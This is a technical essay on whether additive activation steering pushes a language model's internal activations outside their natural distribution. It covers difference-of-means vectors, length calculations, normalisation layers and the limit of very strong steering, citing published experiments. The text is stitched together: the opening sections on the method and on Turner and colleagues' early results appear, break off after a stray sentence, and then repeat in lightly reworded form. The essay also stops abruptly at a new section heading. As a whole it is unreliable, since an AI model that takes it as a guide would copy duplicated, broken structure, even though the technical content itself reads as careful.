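# Whether Additive Steering Pushes Activations off a Model's Natural Distribution

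## Steering by addition and the argument that it leaves the natural distribution

Additive steering changes how a language model writes without retraining it or rewording the prompt. While the model runs, an operator adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal state, which shifts the text toward some trait or topic, such as anger or weddings. A small addition usually leaves the writing fluent, but a large enough one ruins it. The common explanation is that a large addition moves the internal state into a region it never reached during training, so the rest of the network has to work on inputs it wasn't trained to handle. This explanation is plausible, and researchers often assert it in passing, but it combines several claims that need separate evidence.

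### How the method works

A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2-XL, the model behind much of the early steering work, the list is 1,600 numbers long. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with two blocks. An attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block (MLP) works on each token by itself. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each one adds its output to what is already there, so the vector is a running total, and researchers call it the residual stream. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, write out one layer's work on token $i$ roughly like this:

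$$h_{\text{mid}} = h + \text{Attn}(\text{Norm}(h_{1:i})), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(\text{Norm}(h_{\text{mid}}))$$

Here $h$ is the activation, the value of the residual stream for one token at one layer, and $h_{1:i}$ denotes the activations of all tokens up to this one. Norm rescales the input to each block. The stream is already a sum, so steering only adds one more term to it.

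The usual recipe for the steering vector is a difference of means. The researcher collects texts that show a trait ($D^+$) and texts that lack it ($D^-$), runs the model on both sets, records the activations at one layer and one token position (often the last token), and subtracts one average from the other:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-} h$$

Subtracting cancels what the two sets of texts have in common but keeps the differences between them, including unintended ones. If the angry texts are also shorter, $v$ partly represents shortness. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues) averages over many pairs of positive and negative examples, which reduces the effect of quirks in individual texts but not of a difference that runs through the whole set.

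To steer, the operator replaces $h$ with

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where the coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength. Zero leaves the model alone, and a negative value pushes away from the trait. The layer and token position where this happens make up the site. Practice varies on the tokens. Rimsky and colleagues add the vector at every position after the user's prompt, while *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes two modes, one covering all tokens including the prompt and one covering only the tokens the model generates. The added term is the same each time, whatever $h$ happens to be. Its effect is not the same, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out, because the later layers process the sum and the sum depends on the context.

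The coefficient $\alpha$ has no common unit. It multiplies a vector $v$ whose length depends on the model, the layer and the texts used to compute it, and some researchers first rescale $v$ to length one. A coefficient of 5 can therefore change the activation slightly in one experiment and overwhelm it in another.

### Measuring the damage

Degradation here means a loss of fluency, coherence or unrelated ability, not the change the operator intended. Researchers mostly measure it in four ways. Cross-entropy is the average negative log probability a model assigned to each actual next token in a text. Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model was choosing among. Judged coherence is a score, now usually given by a second language model, for whether an answer makes sense as a whole and fits the question. Benchmark accuracy is the share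 of correct answers on a standard test unrelated to the steered trait.

Researchers can use perplexity in two ways that are easy to confuse. They can measure how well the steered model predicts ordinary human text, or how well a separate, unsteered model predicts the text that the steered model generated.

### What the first experiments found

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as Activation Addition. Other groups had already found steering vectors by gradient descent, but Turner's group showed that two short prompts were enough. They ran the model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted the second set of activations from the first, multiplied the difference by a coefficient, and added the result to the activations near the start of another prompt. GPT-2-XL then continued "I hate you because" with a declaration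 of love.

They also measured the size of these additions. For the vector "Anger" minus "Calm", inserted before layer 20, they divided the vector's length by the length of the residual stream at the same position. At a coefficient of 10, which worked well, the addition was nearly ten times as long as the activation it was added to, and the model still wrote sentences. By their rough estimate, around 90% of the next layers' input at those positions came from the steering vector and the rest from the prompt.

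This result counts against the idea that oversized activations ruin the text. Turner and colleagues also tested random vectors, which seem even less natural to add. A random vector as long as the anger vector at coefficient 1 made no visible difference to the completions. One as long as the anger vector at coefficient 10, ten times the length of the activation, changed the completions noticeably, but they stayed about as coherent as unsteered text.

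Still, I would not lean on it too heavily.

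## Steering by addition and the argument that it leaves the natural distribution

Additive steering changes how a language model writes without retraining it or rewording the prompt. While the model runs, an operator adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal state, which shifts the text toward some trait or topic, such as anger or weddings. A small addition usually leaves the writing fluent, but a large enough one ruins it. The common explanation is that a large addition puts the internal state somewhere it never was during training, so the rest of the network receives inputs it wasn't trained to handle. This explanation is plausible, and researchers often assert it in passing, but it combines several claims that need separate evidence.

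### How the method works

A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2-XL, the model behind much of the early steering work, the list is 1,600 numbers long. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with two blocks. An attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block (MLP) works on each token by itself. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each one adds its output to what is already there, so the vector is a running total, and researchers call it the residual stream. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, write out one layer's work on token $i$ roughly like this:

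$$h_{\text{mid}} = h + \text{Attn}(\text{Norm}(h_{1:i})), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(\text{Norm}(h_{\text{mid}}))$$

Here $h$ is the activation (the value of the residual stream for one token at one layer), $h_{1:i}$ is the activations of tokens 1 through $i$, and Norm is a rescaling step at the start of each block. The residual stream is already a sum, so steering only adds one more term to it.

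The usual recipe for the steering vector is a difference of means. The researcher collects texts that show a trait ($D^+$) and texts that lack it ($D^-$), runs the model on both sets, records the activations at one layer and one token position (often the last token), and subtracts one average from the other:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-} h$$

Subtraction cancels what the two sets have in common and keeps whatever differs between them, including differences that weren't intended. If the angry texts also happen to be shorter, $v$ partly represents shortness. Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, average over many pairs of positive and negative examples, which reduces the effect of quirks in single texts but doesn't help with a difference that runs through the whole set.

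To steer, the operator replaces $h$ with

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where the coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength. Zero leaves the model alone, and a negative value pushes away from the trait. The layer and token position where this happens make up the site. Practice varies on the tokens. Rimsky and colleagues add the vector at every position after the user's prompt, while *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes two modes, one covering all tokens including the prompt and one covering only the tokens the model generates. The added term is the same each time, whatever $h$ happens to be. Its effect is not the same, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out, because the later layers process the sum and the sum depends on the context.

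Values of $\alpha$ can't be compared directly across experiments. The coefficient multiplies a vector whose length depends on the model, the layer and the texts used to compute it, and some researchers first rescale $v$ to length one. A coefficient of 5 can therefore make a small change in one experiment and overwhelm the original activation in another.

### Measuring the damage

Degradation here means an unintended loss of fluency, coherence or unrelated ability. Researchers mostly track it in four ways. Cross-entropy is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model assigned to each actual next token in a text. Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy, roughly the number of equally likely options for each token. Judged coherence is a score, now usually assigned by a second language model, for whether an answer makes sense as a whole and fits the question. Benchmark accuracy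 is the share of correct answers on a standard test unrelated to the trait being steered.

Perplexity can measure how well the steered model predicts ordinary human text, or how well a separate, unsteered model predicts the text that the steered model wrote. These two uses are easy to mix up.

### What the first experiments found

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced the method as Activation Addition in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. Other groups had already found steering vectors by gradient descent, but Turner's group showed that two short prompts were enough to make one. They ran the model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted the second prompt's activations from the first's, multiplied the difference by a coefficient, and added the result to the activations near the start of another prompt. GPT-2-XL then continued "I hate you because" with a declaration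 of love.

They also measured the size of these additions. For the vector "Anger" minus "Calm", added before layer 20, they divided the vector's length by the length of the residual stream at the same position. At a coefficient of 10, which steered well, the vector was nearly ten times as long as the activation it was added to. They roughly estimated that around 90% of the input to the next layers at those positions came from the steering vector and the rest from the prompt, yet the model still wrote sentences.

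This counts against the idea that oversized activations wreck the text. The same group's tests with random vectors strengthen the case, since it is hard to think of a less natural thing to add. A random vector as long as the anger vector at coefficient 1 made no visible difference to the completions. One as long as the anger vector at coefficient 10 changed them noticeably, but they stayed about as coherent as unsteered text. However, the group added the vectors only at the first few token positions, so they affected later positions only through attention. When the group modified the last position of the prompt, the syntax reliably broke. The evidence for coherence also comes from reading samples from one fairly small model.

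Turner and colleagues found mixed side effects. A wedding vector at coefficient 1 multiplied GPT-2-XL's perplexity by 0.875 on wedding-related sentences, an improvement, and by 0.994 on unrelated sentences, which is practically no change. Putting the word "weddings" in front of the text instead multiplied perplexity on the unrelated sentences by 1.132. Accuracy on ConceptNet, a test of general knowledge, barely changed. Sentiment steering raised perplexity more. When they steered OPT to turn positive film reviews negative, the perplexity of its output under a separate GPT-3 model rose from 8.95 to 24.2; for Llama 3, it rose from 5.8 to 8.6. They reasonably regard part of that increase as unavoidable, since a review that switches sentiment halfway is less predictable even when it is well written.

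They found a ceiling as well. A wedding vector at coefficient 100 turned the output into broken fragments about weddings.

In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) measured the same collapse in a recent model, Qwen3.5-27B. They ran 313 test prompts at several steering strengths and had a second language model score each answer for coherence from 0 to 100, counting scores above 50 as passes.

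| Coefficient | Answers that passed | Mean coherence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 313 of 313 | 94.05 |
| 3 | 63 of 313 | 26.43 |
| 5 | 4 of 313 | 4.30 |

The drop is steep, but the intervention was strong. The group added vectors at sixteen consecutive layers at once, so their effects accumulated, and built the vectors by subtracting the original model's activations from those of a fine-tuned copy. We therefore can't infer from coefficient 3 in this experiment where a single-layer addition would start to fail. The coherence score also measures only the text, so it doesn't show what happened to the activations, which the common explanation is about.

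### What "natural" means

A model's natural distribution depends on which layer, token position and set of texts a researcher picks. The activations that the unsteered model produces under those choices form the reference distribution. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, use single tokens from web pages at a middle layer, whereas Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, use the last token of prompts that already show the target behaviour. Because the first set is broad and the second narrow, a steered activation could easily be inside one and outside the other.

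A more important ambiguity is whether "natural" means marginally or conditionally natural. Suppose a model is partway through an English contract, just after "the tenant shall", and someone swaps in an activation recorded in the middle of a French novel. That activation is marginally natural because the model produces ones like it whenever it processes French. It is conditionally unnatural because no plausible continuation of this English clause would have produced it. The later layers then process an unfamiliar combination of familiar inputs, with a French activation at the current token and attention blocks that draw on a page of English legal prose.

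Researchers who ablate parts of networks ran into this problem before steering became popular. In *resample ablation*, they replace an activation with one from a different input. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls this probably the most principled option because every inserted value occurs naturally. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) lists resampling from the marginal distribution among the operations that can create inputs that did not occur in training. Both are right, because a value that occurs naturally on its own may never occur in combination with the activations around it.

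Taken literally, conditional naturalness is too strict to be useful. A transformer produces exactly one activation at the site for a given text up to and including the current token, so any change at all is unnatural. The condition has to leave something open, such as the current token, or everything except the genre. Even then, steering is supposed to violate it to some extent, since an anger vector is added to a calm letter to get an activation that the calm letter would not have produced. Some conditional departure is therefore expected, and the open question is whether any text would produce an activation like the steered one.

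### The three claims

The common explanation comes apart into a chain:

1. **Departure.** Adding the vector moves activations outside the region that natural activations occupy.
2. **Unreliability.** Later layers compute unreliably on activations from outside that region.
3. **Cause.** This unreliability is why strongly steered text degrades.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) made an early version of part of this argument about ablation. It said that the altered activations may be impossible to reach on any input, and that the model was never trained to respond coherently to them. Luo and colleagues and Vogels and colleagues apply the whole argument to steering, to motivate methods that keep activations in or near the natural region. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) state it most explicitly in *Why Steering Works*, but as assumptions of a model that they then fit to data.

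*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that adding a difference-of-means vector almost surely produces an activation that no prompt can produce exactly, which is the strictest sense of leaving the natural distribution. Prompts are strings of discrete tokens, so the activations they can produce are isolated points with gaps between them, and the chance that the steered activation exactly matches one of these points is zero. Even a vector built to match another prompt's activation at one token almost surely fails to match at the next. The proof assumes smooth activation functions and randomly initialized weights, conditions that many real models roughly meet.

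This argument does little to settle whether steering ruins text, though. It depends on whether a steered activation exactly equals a natural one, so a vector a millionth as long would also put the activation in a gap, and nobody expects that to hurt the writing. A test worth running would measure how far outside the natural distribution the activation lies, using a specified distance measure and set of reference texts.

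Steering can be reliable even when it moves activations off the natural distribution. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that common interventions do this, sometimes harmlessly and sometimes by activating pathways that are normally dormant. An activation can move far without affecting the output if it moves only in directions that later layers ignore. Leaving the distribution also matters outside steering. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that much interpretability research changes an activation and treats the output as evidence of how the model normally works, which assumes that the model could plausibly be in the altered state.

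Unreliability could be real without being the main cause of the damage. If steering pushes hard enough toward weddings, "wedding" may become the most likely next word at every step. The text would be useless, even though the later layers might be responding correctly to a very strong signal. Similarly, the French activation in the English contract may well disrupt the sentence, although by the marginal standard it never left the natural distribution.

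If distance and incoherence both rise with $\alpha$, that is only weak evidence that distance causes incoherence. Raising $\alpha$ also strengthens the intended signal and obscures more of the prompt, so both would rise even if distance did no harm. Testing the causal claim requires experiments that vary distance while holding these other effects fixed, or the reverse.

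## What addition does to an activation's length, and how normalisation layers respond

Length is the simplest property that steering could push outside its natural range. If a layer only received activations about 100 units long during training, a steered activation 141 units long is outside that range, whatever its direction. The new length can be calculated exactly using geometry, and published measurements show how much lengths vary without steering. Whether 141 is abnormal depends on the model and on which tokens it is compared with. An abnormal length may also matter less than it seems, because most current language models rescale the activation before each block processes it.

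### How much longer a steered activation gets

Let $r$ be the length of the activation $h$ before steering. Rescale the steering vector to length one and call the result $s$. The cosine between $h$ and $s$, also called the concept score, is $c$. It equals 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A vector's squared length is its dot product with itself, so

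$$\|h+\alpha s\|^2 = h\cdot h + 2\alpha\,(h\cdot s) + \alpha^2\,(s\cdot s)$$

Since $h\cdot h = r^2$, $h\cdot s = rc$ and $s\cdot s = 1$, the new length is

$$\|h'\| = \sqrt{r^2 + 2\alpha r c + \alpha^2}$$

If the operator has not rescaled the steering vector, $\alpha$ here stands for the coefficient times the vector's length.

If an activation has length 100 and the steering direction is perpendicular to it, the middle term is zero and Pythagoras's theorem gives the new length. Coefficients of 20, 50 and 100 give lengths of 102, 112 and 141, so an addition a fifth as long as the activation lengthens it by only 2%. This case describes random vectors well, because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. In GPT-2-XL, where each activation has 1,600 numbers, the cosine between two random directions is typically around 0.025 in size.

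Steering vectors are not random, and their cosine with the activation can change the resulting length a good deal. At $c = 0.2$ the same three coefficients give lengths of 106, 120 and 155. At $c = -0.2$ they give 98, 102 and 126, so the smallest addition shortens the activation. A positive coefficient does this whenever $c$ is negative and $\alpha$ is less than $2r|c|$, which is 40 in this example, because the addition first cancels the activation's component in the opposite direction. The length is smallest at $\alpha = r|c|$ and grows from there.

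Shortening is probably common, since operators often steer toward a trait that the text lacks. Vu and Nguyen found that in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the activations of harmful and harmless prompts fall on opposite sides of zero along the refusal direction, which separates the two kinds of prompt. They measured this after normalisation, but if it also holds for the raw residual stream, adding the refusal direction to a harmless prompt's activation shortens it at first.

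The change in length is also a poor guide to how strong the intervention was. With $c = -0.2$ and a coefficient of 50, the activation's length grows by only about 2%, but its direction changes by 29 degrees.

Only the ratio of $\alpha$ to $r$ matters for the proportional change. Dividing the formula by $r$ gives the norm ratio, the length after steering over the length before:

$$\frac{\|h'\|}{r} = \sqrt{1 + 2\frac{\alpha}{r}c + \left(\frac{\alpha}{r}\right)^2}$$

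*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) sets the steering strength as a fraction of each activation's length and tests values from 0 to 1. At a strength of 1, adding a vector perpendicular to the activation lengthens it by 41%, at any layer of any model.

### How much natural lengths vary

Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, measured natural activation lengths in eight models. They recorded the last token's activation at every layer for 5,918 question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions with true and false reference answers. For each layer they computed the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the lengths divided by their mean. In Llama-3.1-8B it ranged from 0.072 to 0.134 in the first three layers and from 0.017 to 0.080 in the later ones, so lengths in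 the later layers typically differ from the mean by about 2% to 8%. Lengths varied less in Qwen2.5-7B, at 0.018 to 0.034 in its later layers, and more in Gemma-2-2B, at 0.054 to 0.128. One layer of GPT-OSS-20B reached 0.146.

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, used a wider range of text, drawn from ten collections that included news, stories, code and biomedical questions. Three quarters of the way through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the coefficient of variation for the last prompt token averaged 8.0%, at the upper end of the other group's range. The average was 52.7% for Gemma-2-9B-it, with values from 17% on biomedical questions to 88% on scientific papers. They suspect the cause is Gemma's design, which normalises each block's output as well as its input.

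The two sets of Gemma results are hard to reconcile. On TruthfulQA alone, Aparin and Gaintseva report 51% for Gemma-2-9B-it, while Dalili and colleagues found at most 13% for Gemma-2-2B. The benchmark was the same, so the difference must come from something else, perhaps model size, instruction tuning or the choice of last token, which was the end of the prompt in one study and the end of an answer in the other. Giving a single figure for Gemma models in general would be rash.

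Operators often steer while the model is generating text, so activation lengths at generated tokens are the more relevant comparison. Aparin and Gaintseva found that these lengths had a coefficient of variation of 12.5% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 21.1% in Gemma-2-9B-it. In Llama-3.1-8B without instruction tuning, it was 89.6%.

We can use these figures to express the calculated lengths in standard deviations. The table assumes that the activation starts at the average length of 100 and that the steering direction is perpendicular to it.

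| Natural activations used for comparison | Coefficient of variation | Length 102 | Length 112 | Length 141 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, tightest later layers | about 2% | 1.0 | 5.9 | 20.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, loosest later layers | 8% | 0.2 | 1.5 | 5.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, generated tokens | 12.5% | 0.2 | 0.9 | 3.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it, last prompt token | 52.7% | under 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

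An activation 41% longer than average can be far outside the normal range in one setting and unremarkable in another. When steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct during generation, a coefficient of half the activation's length keeps its length within one standard deviation of the average, and a coefficient equal to its length takes it past three. Strong steering therefore produces unusual lengths in some widely used models, though moderate steering often doesn't.

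### The odd first token

When all the tokens of a prompt are pooled, the coefficient of variation Aparin and Gaintseva report rises to 140% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 479% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Most of the increase comes from the start of the prompt. If 499 of 500 tokens have length exactly 100 and one has length 3,500, the coefficient of variation is about 140%. A standard deviation computed from such a mixture is almost useless for judging whether 141 is a normal length for an ordinary token.

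*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found that in nearly every model tested, almost any token placed first develops a massive activation in the middle layers, where a few of its numbers become enormous. The first token can attend only to itself because tokens cannot attend to later ones. The attention block therefore applies the same linear transformation to it in every prompt, which pushes it toward a direction that triggers the growth. Full stops and line breaks sometimes go through a similar process. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), the feed-forward block does most of the amplifying, and the affected token can reach hundreds or thousands of times the level of the others.

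The size of the effect varies between models. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) notes that in GPT-2 models the first token's activation is typically close to ten times as long as the others. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) describes a similar imbalance in Gemma 7B that develops differently. All the activations start out long, then the later tokens' activations shrink while the first token's stays long, and the later ones grow again near the end of the network.

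An activation many times the usual length is therefore natural under the marginal distribution, because these models produce one on almost every prompt, but unnatural conditional on a position in the middle of a sentence. Steering also changes the direction of the first token's activation much less. If that activation has length 3,500, adding a perpendicular vector of length 100 turns it by less than two degrees, whereas the same addition turns an ordinary token's activation of length 100 by 45 degrees.

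### Growth with depth

Natural lengths also increase from layer to layer. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) explains this with a simple model in which each layer adds an independent vector of length one to the residual stream. Such vectors are perpendicular on average, so their squared lengths add, and after $L$ layers the stream has a length of about $\sqrt{L}$. If each layer adds a vector of length 25 instead, the stream is about 50 long after 4 layers, 100 after 16 and 200 after 64.

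In real models, an activation's length can grow faster than that. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, point out that each layer computes its output from the residual stream, so the output tends to point partly in the stream's direction. Early in training, this can make the length grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers. Vu and Nguyen describe the growth as exponential and illustrate it with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

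Even slow growth in the stream's length across layers makes a fixed coefficient hard to interpret. In the example, a perpendicular addition of 50 lengthens the stream by 41% after layer 4, by 12% after layer 16 and by 3% after layer 64. If an operator moves a vector to a later layer and the text becomes more fluent, the only reason may be that the addition is now smaller relative to the stream.

### What normalisation removes

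Almost none of this excess length reaches the next block. In the usual design, called pre-norm, each block starts by normalising its own copy of the residual stream. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) notes that most open-weight language models released after 2023, including those in the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families, use a version called RMSNorm. For an activation of $d$ numbers it computes

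$$\text{RMSNorm}(h) = g \odot \frac{h}{\text{RMS}(h)}, \qquad \text{RMS}(h) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} h_i^2}$$

RMSNorm divides every number in the vector by the root mean square, which is the square root of the average of the squared numbers. The vector then has length $\sqrt{d}$, however long it was before. Finally, RMSNorm multiplies each number by its own learned gain. The list of gains is $g$, and $\odot$ means multiplying two lists entry by entry.

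For example, the activation (3, 4, 0, 0) has a root mean square of 2.5, so the division turns it into (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0). Doubling the activation to (6, 8, 0, 0) also doubles the root mean square to 5, so the division gives the same vector.

LayerNorm, the older version, which GPT-2 uses, starts with an extra step, subtracting the activation's mean from each of its numbers. It then divides the results by their standard deviation. The same four numbers become roughly (0.70, 1.26, −0.98, −0.98), and doubling the original numbers still doesn't change the result. LayerNorm then multiplies by learned gains and adds learned offsets. Both versions include a tiny constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero, so the doubling doesn't cancel exactly, but the difference is very slight.

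Model designers rely on this property. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes dividing the stream by the square root of the number of blocks that have contributed so far, to stop it from growing. This leaves the inputs to the blocks almost unchanged, because normalisation would have removed the difference anyway.

Vu and Nguyen conclude that RMSNorm makes any earlier change to an activation effectively length-preserving. This is true of the next block's input. If an operator multiplied the entire activation by 1.41 and changed nothing else, the next block would compute the same output as before, even if no natural activation had ever been that long. This rules out the crudest version of the common explanation, in which excess length directly disrupts the next block.

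Additive steering stretches the activation along one direction rather than scaling the whole vector. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) correctly states that a block's computation depends far more on direction than on scale, but infers that one coordinate can grow very large without much effect on the next block. That doesn't follow, because enlarging a single coordinate also changes the vector's direction. *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026) explains that, in models that generate video, one very large coordinate increases the denominator used in normalisation, which makes every other coordinate smaller.

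### What normalisation leaves behind

The same thing happens to the original content of a steered activation. Dividing the steered activation by its own length gives

$$\frac{h'}{\|h'\|} = \frac{r}{\|h'\|}\,u + \frac{\alpha}{\|h'\|}\,s$$

where $u$ is the direction of the original activation. In the worked case the first fraction is 98% at a coefficient of 20, 89% at 50 and 71% at 100. Everything the activation carried about the text reaches the next block at that fraction of its normal strength. The steering direction arrives at 20%, 45% and 71%. (The squares of the two shares add up to 100%, not the shares themselves.)

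*Chaos in reason* (2026) derives how RMSNorm responds to a small change in its input. The layer removes the part of the change that lies along the activation and divides the rest by the activation's size. A small addition therefore changes the next block's input by about $(\alpha/r)\sqrt{1-c^2}$, relative to that input's length. LayerNorm does the same after subtracting the mean.

The effect of this loss of strength depends on what the block does with its input. Attention decides how much one token draws on another by multiplying a query computed from the first with a key computed from the second. If steering has cut the original content of both tokens to 71% of its strength, the part of the score that comes from that content falls to half, since 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. (Some models normalise queries and keys again, which changes this calculation.) Differences between the tokens' scores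 then shrink, and attention may spread more evenly across the tokens than it should. However, when Turner's group added a vector ten times as long as the activation, the model still wrote sentences, even though the original content at those positions fell to roughly 10% if the two were nearly perpendicular. Positions without the vector kept their content at full strength.

The second remaining effect comes from length. Normalisation changes only the copy of the stream that goes into a block. The block then adds its output to the stream itself, which is still too long. Figliolia and Millidge explain that the same output turns a long stream less than a short one. In the example where each layer adds 25, a perpendicular output turns a stream of length 100 by 14 degrees and a stream of length 141 by 10 degrees. The block can't compensate, because normalisation has already removed the length information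 from its input. Training can match a block's output to the average length at its layer, but that output will be too small for any token whose activation is unusually long.

So every later block has less influence on a lengthened activation, including any block whose output would have counteracted the steering. How much influence these blocks lose depends on where the vector is added. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that in Llama 3.1 70B, layers' contributions drop sharply relative to the residual stream near the middle of the network and stay small until the last few layers. A vector added early therefore weakens larger contributions than one added just past the middle.

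The excess also shrinks as the stream grows. In the same example, adding a perpendicular vector of length 100 after layer 16 makes the stream 41% too long. If the later layers keep adding perpendicular vectors of length 25, the stream's length after layer 64 is 224 instead of 200, which is 12% too long. Real layers respond to the steered input, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

Shrinking the steered activation back to its original length tests only one of the two effects. It restores the influence of later blocks but leaves the original content at 71%, because normalisation gives the next block the same input at either length. If this repairs the text, the excess length was harming it, but if it doesn't, the change of direction could still be the cause.

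Another possible test is to steer a model without normalisation, where the excess length would reach every block. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* describes versions of GPT-2, up to GPT-2-XL, that work without their LayerNorm layers. Turner's group made their largest additions in GPT-2-XL, so repeating those additions with and without LayerNorm would show how much protection normalisation provides. Removing LayerNorm also changes the natural lengths of activations, especially at the first token, so the coefficients would need to be matched to those lengths.

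### The limit of very strong steering

Normalisation also determines what happens when the coefficient grows without bound. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove a result about this limit, their Proposition 4.1. It concerns the logits, the scores a model gives to each possible next token before turning them into probabilities. A model computes them by normalising the final activation and multiplying it by a matrix $W$, a step called unembedding. Suppose an operator adds $\alpha v$ at every token position at some layer, and $v$ is not zero. The steered logits are then

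$$y(\alpha) = \text{LN}\big(h + \alpha v + R(\alpha)\big)W^\top$$

Here LN is the final normalisation layer, of either type, and $R(\alpha)$ stands for what the later blocks add to the stream. The proposition states that

$$y(\alpha) \to \text{LN}(\pm v)\,W^\top \quad \text{as } \alpha \to \pm\infty$$

The proof depends on $R(\alpha)$ staying bounded. Normalisation keeps the input to each later block within a fixed range however large $\alpha$ becomes, so each block's output also stays within a fixed range. Since there are finitely many blocks, their total contribution is bounded. As $\alpha$ increases, $\alpha v$ grows without limit until $h$ and $R(\alpha)$ are negligible beside it. The final normalisation layer then removes the length of $\alpha v$ and keeps its direction.

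The limiting formula does not depend on the prompt, so a model steered this hard gives the same next-token probabilities after any text, at every step while the steering continues. Those probabilities often favour words related to the trait. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered language models with a coefficient of 200, the ten most likely tokens included "horrifying", "murderous" and "deadly" for "evil", and "algebra", "geometric" and "Pythagorean" for "math". At some layers and strengths, the most likely token was instead a punctuation mark, which also produced useless text. Because the probabilities converge as the coefficient grows, the model's cross-entropy on ordinary text levels off.

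This collapse can happen even when every later layer works normally, because the blocks' contribution is too small to affect the result, whatever they compute. Steered activations are far from natural ones in this limit, but the size of $\alpha v$ causes both the distance and the ruined text.

The proposition doesn't specify how large $\alpha$ must be before this happens. In the earlier example with 64 layers, the stream is 100 long after layer 16, where the steering vector is added. With a coefficient of 100, the steering direction has a share of 71% at that point but only 45% at the end, because later layers add so much. With a coefficient of 1,000, its share at the end is 98%. By this rough estimate, the limit applies to additions many times as long as the activation. Text can degrade with much smaller additions, and the proposition doesn't identify the cause in those cases.

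Turner's group got coherent text from tenfold additions, but this doesn't contradict the proposition, because they didn't add $\alpha v$ directly at the later positions, where the model chose its next words.

### Evidence from audio that normalisation softens the mismatch

In *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering*, Staniszewski, Zaleska and colleagues (2026) steer diffusion models, which generate music from a text description by refining noise into audio over many steps. They accept that excessive steering can push activations away from those seen in training and damage the result, but argue that normalisation softens this mismatch. They add their vectors to the outputs of cross-attention blocks, which bring in the text description. In all three of their models, a normalisation layer comes next. In their account, it returns the altered activations toward the statistics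 of training before the next block uses them.

They tested sound quality in one of these models, Ace-Step, with an automatic score for clarity and fidelity on a scale from 1 to 10. Unsteered music scored 7.40, and the average change stayed within 0.16 points (about 2%) across all the strengths they tried. At full strength, adding difference-of-means vectors at all 24 cross-attention layers lowered the score by 0.05, and a sparser kind of vector lowered it by 0.15. When they steered only the two layers that most control musical content, the same methods changed the score by +0.10 and −0.01.

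These results show that a network with normalisation layers can tolerate a useful amount of steering with little loss of sound quality. They are weak evidence that normalisation is the reason, because the group didn't compare models with and without it. Both the all-layer and two-layer versions had normalisation after every steered block, so normalisation alone can't explain why one held up better than the other. The group also capped the strength so that steering changed the music no more than switching to a different prompt would, and expected quality to fall more noticeably well beyond that cap.

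The result is even harder to carry over to language models. The score measures how clean a recording sounds, and text can be clean in that sense, with every word spelled correctly, and still make no sense. A diffusion model also revises the whole clip at every step, whereas a language model continues from the words it has already produced, so an early mistake stays in the text. Normalisation also restores only a few statistics. In GPT-2-XL, LayerNorm sets the average and spread of an activation's 1,600 numbers before applying the learned gains and offsets. An activation can match natural ones on both and still point in a direction that no ordinary text produces.

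## Unfamiliar directions: unequal variance, dependent features and curvature

Natural activations vary widely along some directions and hardly at all along others, some combinations of features never occur, and some concepts lie along curves. Adding a steering vector can therefore make the average activation exactly right while moving individual activations to points that no text would produce.

### The best case for addition

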